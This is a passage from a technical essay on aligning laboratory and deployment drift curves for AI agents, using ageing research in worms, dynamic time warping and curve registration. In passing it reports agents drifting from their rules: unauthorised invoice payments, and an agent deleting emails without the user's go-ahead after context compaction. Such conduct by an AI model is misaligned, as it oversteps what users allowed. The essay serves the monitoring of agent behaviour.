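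Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem. The insulin-signalling mutants at 20 °C passed with a reported p-value above 0.015, so some of them might have failed at the more common threshold of 0.05. On the other hand, very large samples can reveal deviations too small to matter. Tarkhov, Alla and colleagues (2019) point out in *A universal transcriptomic signature of age reveals the temporal scaling* that even repeated batches of one strain in the 2016 data deviated from a perfect stretch. They suggest that random differences in the worms and their surroundings may be the reason.

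Tarkhov and colleagues looked for the same stretch in gene activity, which is closer to a drift trajectory because it gives a value at each age. They took 60 samples from nine groups of worms with average lifespans from 17 to 160 days. They used a formula based on 71 genes to assign each sample a biological age, which had a correlation of 0.54 with age in days. When they divided each worm's age in days by the average lifespan of its group, the correlation rose to 0.86.

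This is impressive for such a wide range of lifespans, and the stretch factors came from the survival data rather than being fitted to the gene curves. But the researchers had trained their formula on thousands of samples from other experiments to predict age as a fraction of lifespan, which favoured the rescaled version. A simpler summary, the main direction of variation in the 60 samples, wasn't accurate enough to show the stretch. Curves can also be highly correlated and still differ in shape. One double mutant's survival curve matched the others poorly, and Tarkhov and colleagues suggest that its development may have been delayed without any change in its rate of ageing.

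### Treatments that change the shape

Some treatments in the 2016 study did not simply stretch the survival curve by a fixed factor. The highest dose of the oxidant changed the curve's shape, and so did crossing the boundary at about 30 °C. Two mutants also had curves of a different shape, one with disrupted feeding and one with defective mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Lifespans in the feeding mutant varied more than a stretch would predict. But when Stroustrup and colleagues changed the temperature of the two mutants, the survival curves did stretch. A fixed factor can therefore describe the effect of one change in conditions but not another in the same animal.

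In *Changes in ferrous iron and glutathione promote ferroptosis and frailty*, Jenkins, James and colleagues (2020) found a clearer failure with two drugs that block a form of cell death caused by iron. SIH roughly doubled the median lifespan, and Lip-1 raised it by about 70%. Across eight experiments, with 700 to 800 worms in each group, neither effect fitted a pure stretch (p < 0.01). SIH greatly reduced the risk of death early in adulthood, but the risk then rose steeply. Lip-1 had little effect early on and mainly reduced the risk later. Temperature changes did produce a stretch in the same laboratory, so the method could detect one.

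Stretching time by a factor of two would correctly describe the effect of SIH on the median worm but would put the early and late deaths at the wrong times. For the same reason, matching one landmark in a laboratory run to one in a deployment gives a value of c but doesn't test whether c is constant.

Other treatments also seem to act at particular ages. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Calorie restriction is the most reasonable anti-ageing intervention*, compared 46 pairs of survival curves from worms and 238 from fruit flies. Some treatments improved survival mainly early in life, some mainly late, and some about equally throughout. They read the data off published graphs and smoothed them with a standard formula, so the details of any one curve are uncertain, but stretching time by a single factor would not easily explain the variety.

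### Different measures, different clocks

Even where survival curves stretch, other signs of ageing may not. Churgin, Jung and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal imaging of Caenorhabditis elegans in a microfabricated device*, kept worms in separate wells and measured how much each one moved after a flash of blue light. When age was expressed as a fraction of life, the activity of long-lived worms did not follow the same curve as that of short-lived worms, as it would have if they had simply aged more slowly. Among 445 ordinary worms, the shortest-lived quarter declined quickly and died, while the longest-lived quarter also declined quickly but then lived for a long time with very little movement, a period an earlier study had called an "extended twilight".

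Long-lived mutants had a similar twilight. One of them carried a mutation in *daf-2*, an insulin-signalling gene. In the 2016 study, a different *daf-2* mutation had stretched the survival curve without changing its shape. The mutations differ, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it suggests that a factor estimated from one measure may not apply to another. An agent's rate of rule-breaking and its memory for facts might need different values of c, or one might stretch while the other changes shape.

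Oswal, Martin and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a much larger sample in *A hierarchical process model links behavioral aging and lifespan in C. elegans*, a study from Stroustrup's group. They recorded when each worm stopped moving vigorously and when it died. If one clock ran at different speeds in different worms, both times would stretch together, and a worm that stayed vigorous for longer would have more time left after that. In a group of 1,441 ordinary worms, the opposite was true. For each extra day of vigorous movement, a worm lived only about 0.8 days longer, so it had less time left after that. Across ten batches totalling 7,861 worms, the figure varied around 0.91, and in seven batches it was below 1. The best-fitting model had at least two physical declines, whose rates tended to vary together from worm to worm.

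Results on this question conflict. *Multidimensional phenotyping predicts lifespan and quantifies health in Caenorhabditis elegans* reviews earlier work in which the healthy part of life lengthened along with lifespan in *daf-2* mutants, and other work in which mainly the frail part grew. In Churgin and colleagues' own experiments, a strong oxidant made worms decline about 20 times faster than normal, but the shape of the decline was similar. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the curves was 4.1% for ordinary worms and 13.2% for one long-lived mutant. These figures include a correction for the average difference in activity, so matching the curves required adjusting height as well as time. When the worms received the oxidant on day 9 instead of day 1, the slow early part of the decline was missing, as expected if they had already gone through it at normal speed.

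The age at which a treatment acts may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Strong inhibition of insulin/IGF-1 signaling in early-mid adulthood compresses morbidity*, removed the protein made by *daf-2* at chosen ages. Removing it in early to middle adulthood shortened the period of ill health, but removing it later accelerated ageing, so a single factor can't describe the effect of this intervention.

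### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the mechanism

Stroustrup and colleagues argued from their survival curves that if a treatment only stretches the curve, it must change everything that affects the risk of death to the same extent throughout adult life. The equivalent claim for agents would be that a good fit with h(t) = t/c shows that the compressed run sped up every cause of drift equally.

Frank and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. They imagine a worm that dies after passing through a series of stages, each with its own average waiting time. Suppose five stages take ten days each on average and five take one day, so the average lifespan is 55 days. If a treatment cuts the slow stages to a tenth of a day each and leaves the others alone, the average lifespan falls to 5.5 days. With these numbers, chosen here for simplicity, the new survival curve is exactly the old one compressed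 tenfold, because both sets consist of five long stages and five stages a tenth as long. But the treatment made half the stages a hundred times faster and didn't affect the rest.

Their other counterexample has stages with steadily increasing rates. If the average waits are 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days and a treatment removes the longest, the remaining waits are the same as if every original wait had been halved, except that the half-day wait is missing. Its absence makes little difference, so the survival curve shrinks to about half its length and keeps nearly the same shape. An analyst would estimate a stretch factor of one half, although no stage had become faster.

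A nonlinear warp can mislead in the same way. In some cancers, risk rises roughly as a power of age, and the power depends on how many protective mechanisms have to fail first. Frank found that the power is lower by about one in people who inherit a mutation predisposing them to colorectal cancer or to retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye. A warp of the form a·t^p could turn one group's risk curve into the other's. However, Frank attributes the difference to carriers being born with one protection already missing, not to a different time scale.

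Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexamples don't prove that the worms work like this. The 2016 paper also partly addresses the counterexamples by noting that when the causes of death depend on one another, a treatment can act on them unequally and still stretch the curve. Stroustrup (2019) wrote more cautiously in *HOW MANY MOLECULAR MECHANISMS MUST BE ALTERED SIMULTANEOUSLY TO SLOW AGING* that the stretch "suggests a common physiologic path".

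Researchers have to intervene in two processes to find out whether they share a mechanism. They could improve the summariser in both the laboratory and the deployment and see whether drift slows by the same proportion. The laboratory agent might drift because of repeated summarising, and the deployed agent because its facts are out of date. In that case, the two original curves might still match perfectly at c = 3, but a better summariser would slow drift only in the laboratory.

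## Matching point to point with dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping pairs two lists of recorded scores in order, choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference between matched scores. It uses no formula for the warp, so the local rate can change at every point. A fixed stretch, by contrast, has a single adjustable number, and a power of time or an exponential bend has only one or two more.

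Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition. Someone who says a word slowly doesn't draw out all its sounds equally, so early attempts to correct for differences in speed with a linear stretch fell short. *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition* (Sakoe and Chiba, 1978) set out rules and a procedure that researchers still use.

### Filling in the table

Call the laboratory scores x₁ to xₘ and the deployment scores y₁ to yₙ. A path is a list of pairs (i, j), each matching laboratory score i with deployment score j. It has to obey three rules:

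- Order: neither i nor j ever goes down.
- Continuity: neither goes up by more than one at a time, so the path can't skip a score.
- Endpoints: the first scores form a pair, and so do the last.

Each pair costs |xᵢ − yⱼ|, and a path costs the sum of its pairs. The cheapest path comes from a table with one cell for each possible pair, which a computer fills in from the top left:

D(i,j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min(D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1)).

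D(i, j) is the smallest total distance along any path from the start to the pair (i, j). The formula works because a path can enter a cell only from the cell above, the cell to the left or the cell diagonally above and to the left, so the best path comes through whichever of those has the smallest D.

Suppose an agent's score is the number of times it breaks an instruction in ten tests. The laboratory scores are 0, 1, 3, 3 and the deployment scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 3. The table below gives D, with laboratory scores down the side and deployment scores along the top.

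| | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | **0** |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | **0** |

The third cell in the second row pairs a 1 with a 1, so it adds no distance. The cells above it and to its left both hold 1, but its diagonal neighbour holds 0, so the cell gets 0. The bottom right corner gives the total distance for the whole match, which is also 0. We recover the path, shown in bold, by starting at that corner and repeatedly stepping back to the neighbour with the smallest value. This path matches the laboratory 0 with both deployment 0s, the laboratory 1 with both deployment 1s, and both laboratory 3s with the single deployment 3. The table has 129 allowed paths, but filling in its 20 cells is enough to find the best one.

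Now suppose the deployment scores are 0, 2, 2, 3, 3. No laboratory score equals 2, so each of the deployment's 2s has to pair with a 1 or a 3, and the cost rises to 2. More than one path now has the lowest cost, because the first 2 goes with the laboratory's 1 but the second can go with either the 1 or the 3. Software will break the tie by an arbitrary rule and report one path, so an analyst who looks only at the output may not realise that another fits equally well.

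Sakoe and Chiba preferred a symmetric version that counts a diagonal step twice, giving it the same weight as one step across plus one step down, which reach the same point. The weights then add up to m + n for every path, so dividing the total by m + n gives an average mismatch. They also tried an asymmetric version that counts only progress along one record. If that record is the deployment, each deployment check counts once, as it does when fitting a fixed stretch by least squares, but some laboratory scores can be left out of the total. In 3,000 trials with Japanese digits spoken by ten men, the symmetric version made fewer errors.

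A path also doesn't fully define a warp, because it can pair one point with several. If one deployment check pairs with three laboratory sessions, h(t) has three candidate values on that day, and the analyst has to choose one, such as the middle value. If three deployment checks pair with one session, h(t) stays constant across those checks. The resulting h(t) is a staircase, so its slope at any given moment is a poor estimate of the local rate.

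### The invoice agent again

The invoice example shows how this freedom affects drift curves. The laboratory run and each deployment have seven checks, spaced ten sessions apart in the laboratory, from 0 to 60, and 30 days apart in deployment. The table gives the total mismatch between the laboratory run and each deployment under four rules.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point by point | 0 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
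| Pairs at most one check out of step | 0 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Any path with matched endpoints | 0 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Any path, with the laboratory end free | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Compared point by point, B (the straight line) and C (which rises and then falls) differ from the laboratory run by about the same amount. Dynamic time warping removes nearly two thirds of B's mismatch but none of C's, because C falls while the laboratory curve only rises, and in this case the path with the least total mismatch is the diagonal.

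The path for B pairs day 30 with session 0, days 60 and 90 with session 10, day 120 with session 20, day 150 with sessions 30 and 40, and day 180 with sessions 50 and 60. The laboratory clock therefore starts slowly and speeds up, much as it did with the exponential bend. Over a third of the remaining mismatch comes from day 30, because the laboratory has no check between sessions 0 and 10 to match it. More frequent laboratory checks would make B fit even better, but the path would be the same whether B's clock was uneven or its drift had no ceiling.

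The drop from 0.73 to 0.26 is weak evidence that timing was the problem. When two records have the same number of points, the point-by-point comparison is one of the allowed paths, so the best path can never give a larger distance. Dau, Silva and colleagues note in *Optimizing Dynamic Time Warping's Window Width for Time Series Data Mining Applications* that the point-by-point distance is an upper bound and the unrestricted distance a lower bound, with intermediate window widths giving distances between the two. Some improvement is therefore expected even when the two clocks agree perfectly.

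### Every point has to match something

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates*, point out that dynamic time warping "must explain all the data". They give the example of two one-minute heart recordings, one with 98 beats and the other with 103. The method will pair them off, but five of the beats have no true partner, so the pairing is meaningless. Deployment records will often have stretches like this. If an operator changes the model and the agent behaves oddly for two weeks, those checks still have to pair with some laboratory session, even if nothing of the kind happened in the laboratory. (Some other alignment methods can leave such stretches unmatched.)

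When a stretch of one series has no good counterpart in the other, dynamic time warping often adds the least mismatch by matching the whole stretch to a single point of roughly the right height. Ratanamahatana and Keogh, in *Making Time-series Classification More Accurate Using Learned Constraints*, describe one point of a heart recording matching an entire heartbeat in another. Researchers call such a point a singularity. Sakoe and Chiba had already seen the danger in speech, where a brief moment in a consonant may resemble the whole of a long steady vowel. In a drift record, four months of deployment could likewise be matched to one laboratory session. The path would then imply that the agent had stopped changing for four months, although the data show only that its scores stayed closer to that session's score than to the others.

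Sakoe and Chiba addressed this by limiting the slope of the path. After m consecutive steps along one record, the path must take at least n diagonal steps before it can go that way again, and P = n/m measures how strict the limit is. With P = 0 there is no limit, and an infinite P allows only the diagonal. In their trials with digits, P = 1 was best for the asymmetric version, while the symmetric version did equally well at every setting up to P = 1.

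A slope limit also restricts which records an analyst can compare. Rabiner, Rosenberg and Levinson (1978), in *Considerations in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Discrete Word Recognition*, used a maximum slope of two to one. They observed that only one path remains if one word is exactly twice as long as the other, and that in practice a ratio of about 1.5 is the most that leaves a reasonable choice of paths. A laboratory run with 50 checks and a deployment with ten have a ratio of five to one, far outside that range. The analyst would have to resample one of them first, which amounts to choosing a compression factor before the warping starts.

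A subtler problem is that noise can look like a delay. Suppose two agents both break an instruction in a quarter of cases and neither is changing. In five checks of 20 tests each, one breaks the instruction 5, 6, 5, 4 and 5 times, and the other 5, 5, 6, 5 and 4 times. Comparing the counts check by check gives a total mismatch of 4. Dynamic time warping reduces this to 1 by matching the second list to the first with a delay of one check. If the checks are monthly, the warping path shows the second agent running a month behind the first, although the variation is due to chance and neither record contains any information about timing.

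The method gives a difference of one violation the same weight on a steep part of the curve, where timing matters, as on a flat part, where it's probably noise. Smoothing the scores beforehand would help.

### The distance depends on how often one checks

Stretching one of two records beforehand can change the dynamic time warping distance between them, even though the method stretches time freely. Jain (2019) shows this in *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* and admits to having suggested otherwise in earlier work.

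A small counterexample uses the series (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The second is the first with its last value repeated, and the distance between them is 0. Jain adds up squared differences, so comparing (0, 1) with (0, 2) gives a total of (0 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² = 1. Comparing (0, 1, 1) with (0, 2) gives 2, because the extra 1 also pairs with the 2. Two series at distance 0 from each other can therefore be at different distances from a third.

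Jain also proves that repeating values in a series can never bring it closer to another series. Suppose a company compares two compressed runs to see which is more like its deployment. Both runs trace the same curve, but the second includes a few extra checks on the plateau that repeat the plateau's score exactly. The second run's distance from the deployment will then be equal to or greater than the first's, whatever the deployment looks like. Similarly, if an agent has levelled off at 0.62 and the laboratory curve at 0.57, every further check on the deployment adds about 0.05 to the total distance without revealing anything new about the shape. Dividing the total by the length of the path stops this growth, but a long plateau can then dilute a serious mismatch early on.

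Jain solves this by collapsing every run of equal values to a single value before comparing. In the first worked example, both records become 0, 1, 3 and the distance is still 0. In the second, the deployment becomes 0, 2, 3, and the distance falls from 2 to 1. In real data, two 720-point recordings of kitchen appliances shrank to 25 and 35 points, and their distance fell from 73.2 to 49.1. When Jain used the collapsed series to classify new recordings, error rates were practically the same as before, and the computation often took less time and storage.

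Collapsing repeated scores is less useful for drift records, because noisy scores seldom repeat exactly. It also discards durations, which an analyst needs to estimate a compression factor. An agent that stayed at one level for six months would look the same as one that passed through it in a week. It's simpler to measure both records at evenly spaced times and use the same number of checks in every comparison.

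### Leaving the end free

The endpoint rule is wrong for a deployment that is still running. Suppose deployment A, which follows the laboratory curve exactly at three days per session, has reached day 90. Its four scores so far are 0, 0.236, 0.379 and 0.466. Matching the endpoints forces day 90 to pair with session 60, and sessions 40 and 50 end up paired with day 90 too. The mismatch is 0.24, although the two processes are identical.

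The usual remedy is to let the last deployment day pair with any laboratory session. The table stays the same, but the total is now the smallest value in the last column instead of the value in the bottom right corner. For deployment A at day 90, this gives a total of 0 at session 30, which is correct.

Speech researchers needed something similar because it's hard to tell where a spoken word begins and ends, especially if the speaker breathes out audibly afterwards. Rabiner and colleagues, at Bell Laboratories, let both ends of the path move by up to 75 milliseconds. They tested this on ten words spoken by 100 people, matching each of 99 speakers to the remaining one. In all 990 comparisons, the distance with free ends was no larger than the distance with fixed ends. But free ends generally reduced the distances between different words too, so a smaller distance didn't prove that the method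 was better. The researchers had to work out whether matching and non-matching words had become easier to tell apart. Under their assumptions about how the distances were distributed, the words had become easier to tell apart, and free ends gave the lowest probability of error.

That analysis required about a hundred examples of the same word and a hundred of different words. An analyst with only one deployment can see the distance fall, but not how far it would have fallen for a deployment that worked differently.

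Deployment C's mismatch drops from 0.77 with matched endpoints to 0.35 with the laboratory end free, but the new match is badly misleading. It pairs days 30 and 60 with session 10 and everything from day 90 onwards with session 20, so the agent's peak at 0.45 and its fall to 0.30 are both matched to a single laboratory score of 0.379. If every score comes from 100 invoices, no remaining gap is larger than about one and a half standard errors, so the match looks fine. The analyst would conclude that the agent had drifted a third of the way along the laboratory curve and then paused.

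The deployment scores alone would have raised more suspicion, since they fall by a little over two standard errors from day 90 to day 180. It therefore makes sense to check whether each record rises or falls before aligning them, and to treat any long run of days matched to a single session as a warning.

A free end can also leave the estimate of progress very uncertain. For deployment B, stopping at session 40, 50 or 60 gives a total mismatch of 0.25, 0.26 or 0.26. The algorithm reports session 40, but that match is barely better than the other two because the laboratory curve is nearly flat by then. An operator estimating how much drift is still to come should look at the whole last column of the table, not just its minimum.

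Paths that stop early also have an unfair advantage if they contain fewer pairs, because fewer mismatches are added up. Rabiner and colleagues corrected for this by scaling up the total whenever a path reached the end of one word too soon. The asymmetric version avoids the problem when the laboratory end is the free one, because it counts each deployment check exactly once.

### How wide a window?

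The most common way to restrict the path is a window around the diagonal. Sakoe and Chiba required |i − j| ≤ r, so the positions of paired points differ by at most r. In the invoice example, a window of one check allows the deployment to run up to 30 days ahead or behind, and B's mismatch rises from 0.26 to 0.38. When records differ in length, analysts usually resample them to the same length and give the window as a percentage of that length.

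Most evidence on the right width comes from classification, in which a program gives each new series the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection, such as recordings of known gestures. Many researchers had been using a width of 10%, inherited from speech recognition. Ratanamahatana and Keogh, in *Everything you know about Dynamic Time Warping is Wrong*, tried every width from 0% to 100% on seven collections. The most accurate width was 1% for one collection, 3% for four, 8% for one and 10% for one. They concluded that "a little warping is a good thing" but that too much is harmful.

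Later work supports this. Wu and Keogh report that the error rate for one collection of gestures was 5.2% with no warping, 3.4% with a 4% window and 10.8% with unlimited warping. Across 128 collections, the best window width was rarely above 10%.

Dau and colleagues built an example to show why unlimited warping does harm. Each series is 500 random numbers with one high plateau, in the first half for one class and in the second half for the other. Without warping, a clustering program couldn't separate the classes, because plateaus of the same class rarely overlapped exactly. With a 10% window, it separated them correctly. With unlimited warping it failed again, because an early plateau could match a late one. For the same reason, unlimited warping would make an agent that changes abruptly in its first month look like one that changes abruptly in its fifth.

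There are several reasons not to apply the 5% or 10% from this literature to a laboratory run and a deployment.

The best width depends on how many labelled series there are. When Ratanamahatana and Keogh removed series from their collections at random, accuracy fell and the best width grew. Dau and colleagues found a best width of 46% with 32 series of the plateau type, and it shrank as they added more. Large collections probably need little warping because they usually contain a neighbour with nearly the right timing already, whereas a single laboratory run offers no choice of neighbours.

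The best width also depends on the task. On a collection of Swedish leaf outlines, a little warping slightly improved classification but made clustering much worse. The Rand index, the share of pairs that a clustering correctly puts together or keeps apart, fell from 0.87 with no warping to 0.32 with a 10% window. On another collection, clustering kept improving as the window widened to 9%, where it became perfect. If a width that works for classification doesn't work for clustering the same data, there is little reason to expect it to work for estimating a warp.

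A width that sorts series well need not reflect how much their timing differs. Dau and colleagues made two sets of series that differed only in whether the plateaus were narrow or broad, and added the same amount of random warping to both. Without any correction for warping, clustering failed on the narrow plateaus but still worked on the broad ones. They conclude that even when one knows exactly how much warping the data contain, the best width may be zero. A classifier can find the right nearest neighbour even if the path matches the wrong moments, but estimating h requires a correct path.

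Choosing a window width is also hard without enough labels. Dau and colleagues had only 20 labelled recordings for telling forward falls from backward falls. The standard procedure, which tests each width on the labelled series themselves, selected no warping and misclassified 36% of new falls, while a 7% window would have misclassified 25%. Their own procedure, which adds artificially warped copies of the labelled series, selected a 9% window and misclassified 28.5%. With one laboratory run and one deployment, there is no label to test against, because whether the two follow the same process is the question. The analyst also can't just choose the width that gives the smallest distance. Widening the window never increases the distance, so no narrower window can give a smaller distance than the widest.

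Another problem is that the window follows the diagonal, which corresponds to a fixed compression factor. If a deployment has run for 180 days and the laboratory run has 60 sessions, that factor is three days per session. When the deployment is unfinished, the factor only reflects the length of each recording. A narrow window would then force the estimate towards an arbitrary value, and a wide one would permit the mistakes described above.

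Knowledge of the process is a better basis for choosing a window. Wu and Keogh consider a live version of a four-minute song and assume it will never be more than two seconds ahead of or behind the recording, which gives a window of 0.83%. An agent's operator might use the logs to work out how far the busiest and quietest months could have shifted the timing, but this only helps if drift depends on the amount of work.

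### A smooth version

Haney, Lahouel and colleagues replace the staircase with a smooth curve in *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026). Each moment of one record moves along the time axis at a speed that depends only on its position, and they look for the speeds that carry the first record onto the second. Two different moments can never merge under such a flow, although a long stretch can still shrink to a very short one. The result is a proper warp with a slope everywhere. A penalty on large speeds limits how far the warp can bend.

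Smoothness alone didn't make classification more accurate. On 85 collections, DiffTW beat unrestricted dynamic time warping on 39, lost on 43 and tied on 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.32). Ordinary dynamic time warping with a tuned window beat DiffTW on 48 collections and lost on 32 (p = 0.0016). DiffTW did particularly badly on records of electrical appliances that sit idle and then draw short bursts of power, where its accuracy was 9%, compared with 64% for the unrestricted method. It also had trouble with rapid fluctuations. DiffTW would suit a slow decline in an agent's memory better than a record with sudden breaks or a lot of noise. It also fixes both endpoints, so in its present form it doesn't suit an unfinished deployment.

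Haney and colleagues found a way to tune the warp without testing it on labelled series. They took a pair of series averaged from training examples of the same class, fitted the warp to every other time point and measured how well it predicted the points in between. They then swapped the two halves and chose the settings with the smallest average error. An analyst could do the same with one laboratory run and one deployment, but would need enough checks, since six monthly checks would leave only three in each half.

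This procedure should catch a warp that bends to fit noise, since noise at one check doesn't predict noise at the next. It wouldn't catch a smooth warp that fits for the wrong reason, as the exponential bend may do for deployment B.

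## Lining up whole curves by registration

Registration turns each record into a smooth curve and then estimates a smooth warp between the curves. This warp has a slope at every moment, unlike the staircase of matched pairs that dynamic time warping returns, so an analyst can read the local rate directly from it. Registration methods come from functional data analysis, a branch of statistics that treats a whole curve as a single observation.

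Smoothing usually means fitting a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join without a kink, with a penalty on sharp bends. Marron and colleagues smoothed chemical spectra of wines this way, with a join at every measurement and only a light penalty. This works when measurements are dense. Six checks of an agent, each a month apart, leave such wide gaps that the choice of smoother largely determines the shape of the curve. Smoothing across a model replacement also turns a sudden jump into a slope lasting weeks, so it is safer to smooth the data before and after the replacement separately.

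The warp has to be smooth too, and it has to keep increasing. One way to guarantee both is to write it as

h(t) = C₀ + C₁ ∫₀ᵗ e^(W(v)) dv, with C₁ > 0.

W can be any smooth function, because e^W is always positive. W is the logarithm of the local rate, up to an additive constant. A constant W gives the fixed stretch, W(t) = βt gives the exponential bend, and a spline for W gives a warp that can speed up and slow down several times.

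A laboratory that averages several runs may need to register them before comparing the average with a deployment. In the wine spectra, acidity shifts the ethanol peaks sideways by different amounts. The average over 40 wines therefore has peaks that are much wider than the individual ones and lower than almost all of them, with a step on the way down that no single wine shows. Similarly, if each laboratory run drops suddenly at a different session, the average declines gradually. A warp fitted to that average would match the deployment to a gradual decline that no agent produced.

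### Matching known events

Landmark registration needs the least mathematics. The analyst finds events that occur in both records, pairs them up and interpolates between them. Suppose event k falls on day t_k of the deployment and at session s_k in the laboratory. For a day t between events k and k+1, straight-line interpolation gives

h(t) = s_k + (s_{k+1} − s_k)(t − t_k)/(t_{k+1} − t_k).

The local rate then jumps at every landmark. *Warped Functional Analysis of Variance* (2013) avoids the jumps by joining the same points with cubic curves whose slopes match where they meet.

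*Review of Functional Data Analysis* (2015) calls landmark registration the gold standard for alignment when clear features appear in every curve, but adds that in noisy records they often don't. *Pairwise Dynamic Time Warping for Event Data* (2012) explains that every curve also needs the same number of landmarks, in the same order and with the same meaning. If one child has two mid-growth spurts and another has only one, it's unclear which of the two matches the other child's. In an example in *Data-Driven, Soft Alignment of Functional Data Using Shapes and Landmarks* (2022), one curve has a single peak and the other has several. The researchers match the single peak to the last of the others, but a different choice would have given a different warp.

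In agent records, a model replacement looks like the best landmark, since someone chose to make it and may have recorded the date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reconstructs such dates for an agent that conducts job interviews by voice. The code repository shows three updates to the production system between late March and the end of August 2026 that could have changed the agent's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. A fourth update, on 20 August, only moved login credentials and would have been a false landmark. These dates are when the code changed, and the researchers assume that each new version began serving users at the same time.

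Suppliers also change models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Its test tracks the probabilities a model assigns to a single token and is cheap enough to run continuously, so an operator could use it to date such changes.

However, the date of a replacement may contain no information about drift. Suppose a laboratory applied the interview agent's three updates at sessions 10, 40 and 50. Interpolation would match 1 June to session 26. It would also give a local rate of 0.32 sessions a day between the April update and the first July one, and 0.77 between the two in July. Both rates depend only on the two update schedules, not on anything the agents did. Similarly, the model swap in AgingBench comes at session 30 because Zhu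 and colleagues scheduled it then. A replacement shows which stretches of the two records can correspond, but it helps relate their time scales only if the experimenters placed it after an equivalent amount of work.

Compactions are better in this respect. They happen when an agent's context fills up, so their number reflects how much text the agent has worked through. They also cause some drift directly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of an agent's three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could reread their files, but the rules were only in the context. If the laboratory and the deployment use the same summariser, pairing their tenth compactions should match agents that have lost about the same number of rules.

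A single compaction can have a large effect. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting until the user said so. It never deleted an email before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. Compactions had almost no effect on persona drift, so they would not serve as landmarks for aligning persona-drift curves.

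Using the first breach of a rule as a landmark is circular, because the breach is itself a drift event. It forces the two curves to agree at a point where the comparison was supposed to test whether they agree. In the invoice example, the laboratory agent's rate of unauthorised payments reaches 0.3 at session 14, and deployment B, whose curve is a straight line, reaches it on day 95. If an analyst pairs those two moments, along with the starts and ends, and interpolates linearly between them, the largest gap between the curves shrinks from 0.19 to 0.07. A gap of 0.07 is about one standard error with 100 invoices in each setting. The single landmark has therefore removed most of the difference without any evidence that the deployment's clock was uneven.

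The date of a first breach also depends largely on luck. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tests and isn't drifting, its first breach comes at test 50 on average, but the middle 95% of first breaches range from test 2 to test 183. Testing more often also makes the date earlier. The day a smoothed curve crosses a threshold is more stable, though Marron and colleagues warn that a curve may cross the same threshold several times in quick succession. They also note that landmarks leave out whatever the curves show between one landmark and the next.

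### Fitting one curve to another

Least-squares registration uses the whole curve. It takes the laboratory curve x as a template and looks for the warp that minimises

∫ [y(t) − x(h(t))]² dt.

This is the continuous version of the sum of squares for a fixed stretch, with a function h in place of the single number c. When there are many curves and no obvious template, statisticians start from the average curve, align every curve to it, recalculate the average and repeat. The average usually stops changing much after a few rounds.

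Marron and colleagues show that least squares with a flexible warp can distort curves that are already aligned. They took a bell-shaped curve and a scaled copy of it, so the two peaks differed in height but stood at the same place. The correct answer was not to warp at all, but least squares found a warp that cut the distance between the curves from 0.500 to 0.024. The warp ran slowly through the heights that the two curves shared and very quickly through the part of the taller peak that the shorter one couldn't match, squeezing that part into a spike with almost no area, an effect statisticians call pinching.

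Drift curves can pinch in the same way. Suppose a laboratory agent's violation rate climbs steadily to 0.6 at session 30 and falls back to 0 by session 60. A deployed agent follows the same course at exactly three days per session, but its rate peaks at 0.4, so the two curves differ only in height. A flexible warp can fit them almost perfectly by spreading the first 20 laboratory sessions over the first 90 days, passing through sessions 20 to 40 almost instantly, and spreading the last 20 sessions over the remaining 90 days. But the warp is wrong throughout, because it implies four and a half days per session before and after day 90, instead of three, and has the agent pass through a third of the laboratory history on day 90.

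Restricting the warp helps. Marron and colleagues point out that a warp that can only slide the curve sideways gives the correct answer for the two bell curves, and penalties on bending reduce pinching too. Another remedy is to change the criterion. If a stricter judge may have multiplied all the deployment scores by some factor, the analyst can look for the warp that makes the curves as nearly proportional as possible, by maximising

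∫ x(h(t)) y(t) dt / √(∫ x(h(t))² dt · ∫ y(t)² dt).

The correct warp for the two agents above, h(t) = t/3, gives this correlation its maximum value of 1, so pinching cannot improve on it. But the pinched warp scores almost as well, because its spike has almost no area here either. Marron and colleagues therefore use this criterion for delays and fixed stretches, and a different one for flexible warps.

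Least squares also gives different distances depending on which curve moves. Marron and colleagues illustrate this with two step-shaped curves. As a numerical version, suppose both records are rescaled to run from time 0 to time 1, the laboratory curve jumps from 0 to 0.6 at time 0.25, and the deployment curve jumps from 0 to 0.4 at time 0.75. Moving the laboratory jump to 0.75 leaves a height difference of 0.2 over the last quarter of the record, so the squared distance is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. Moving the deployment jump to 0.25 leaves the same difference over three quarters of the record, so the squared distance is 0.03. Letting both curves move is worse, because the two warps can then squeeze the stretch where the curves differ into almost no time, and the distance drops to practically zero.

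### The square-root velocity method

To avoid both problems, Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric*, compare a transformed version of the slopes instead of the curves themselves. For a curve x with slope x′, the transform is

q(t) = sgn(x′(t)) √|x′(t)|,

where sgn is +1 when the curve rises and −1 when it falls. A violation rate that rises by 0.04 a week has q = 0.2, and one that falls by 0.04 a week has q = −0.2. The distance between two curves is the square root of ∫ [q₁(t) − q₂(t)]² dt.

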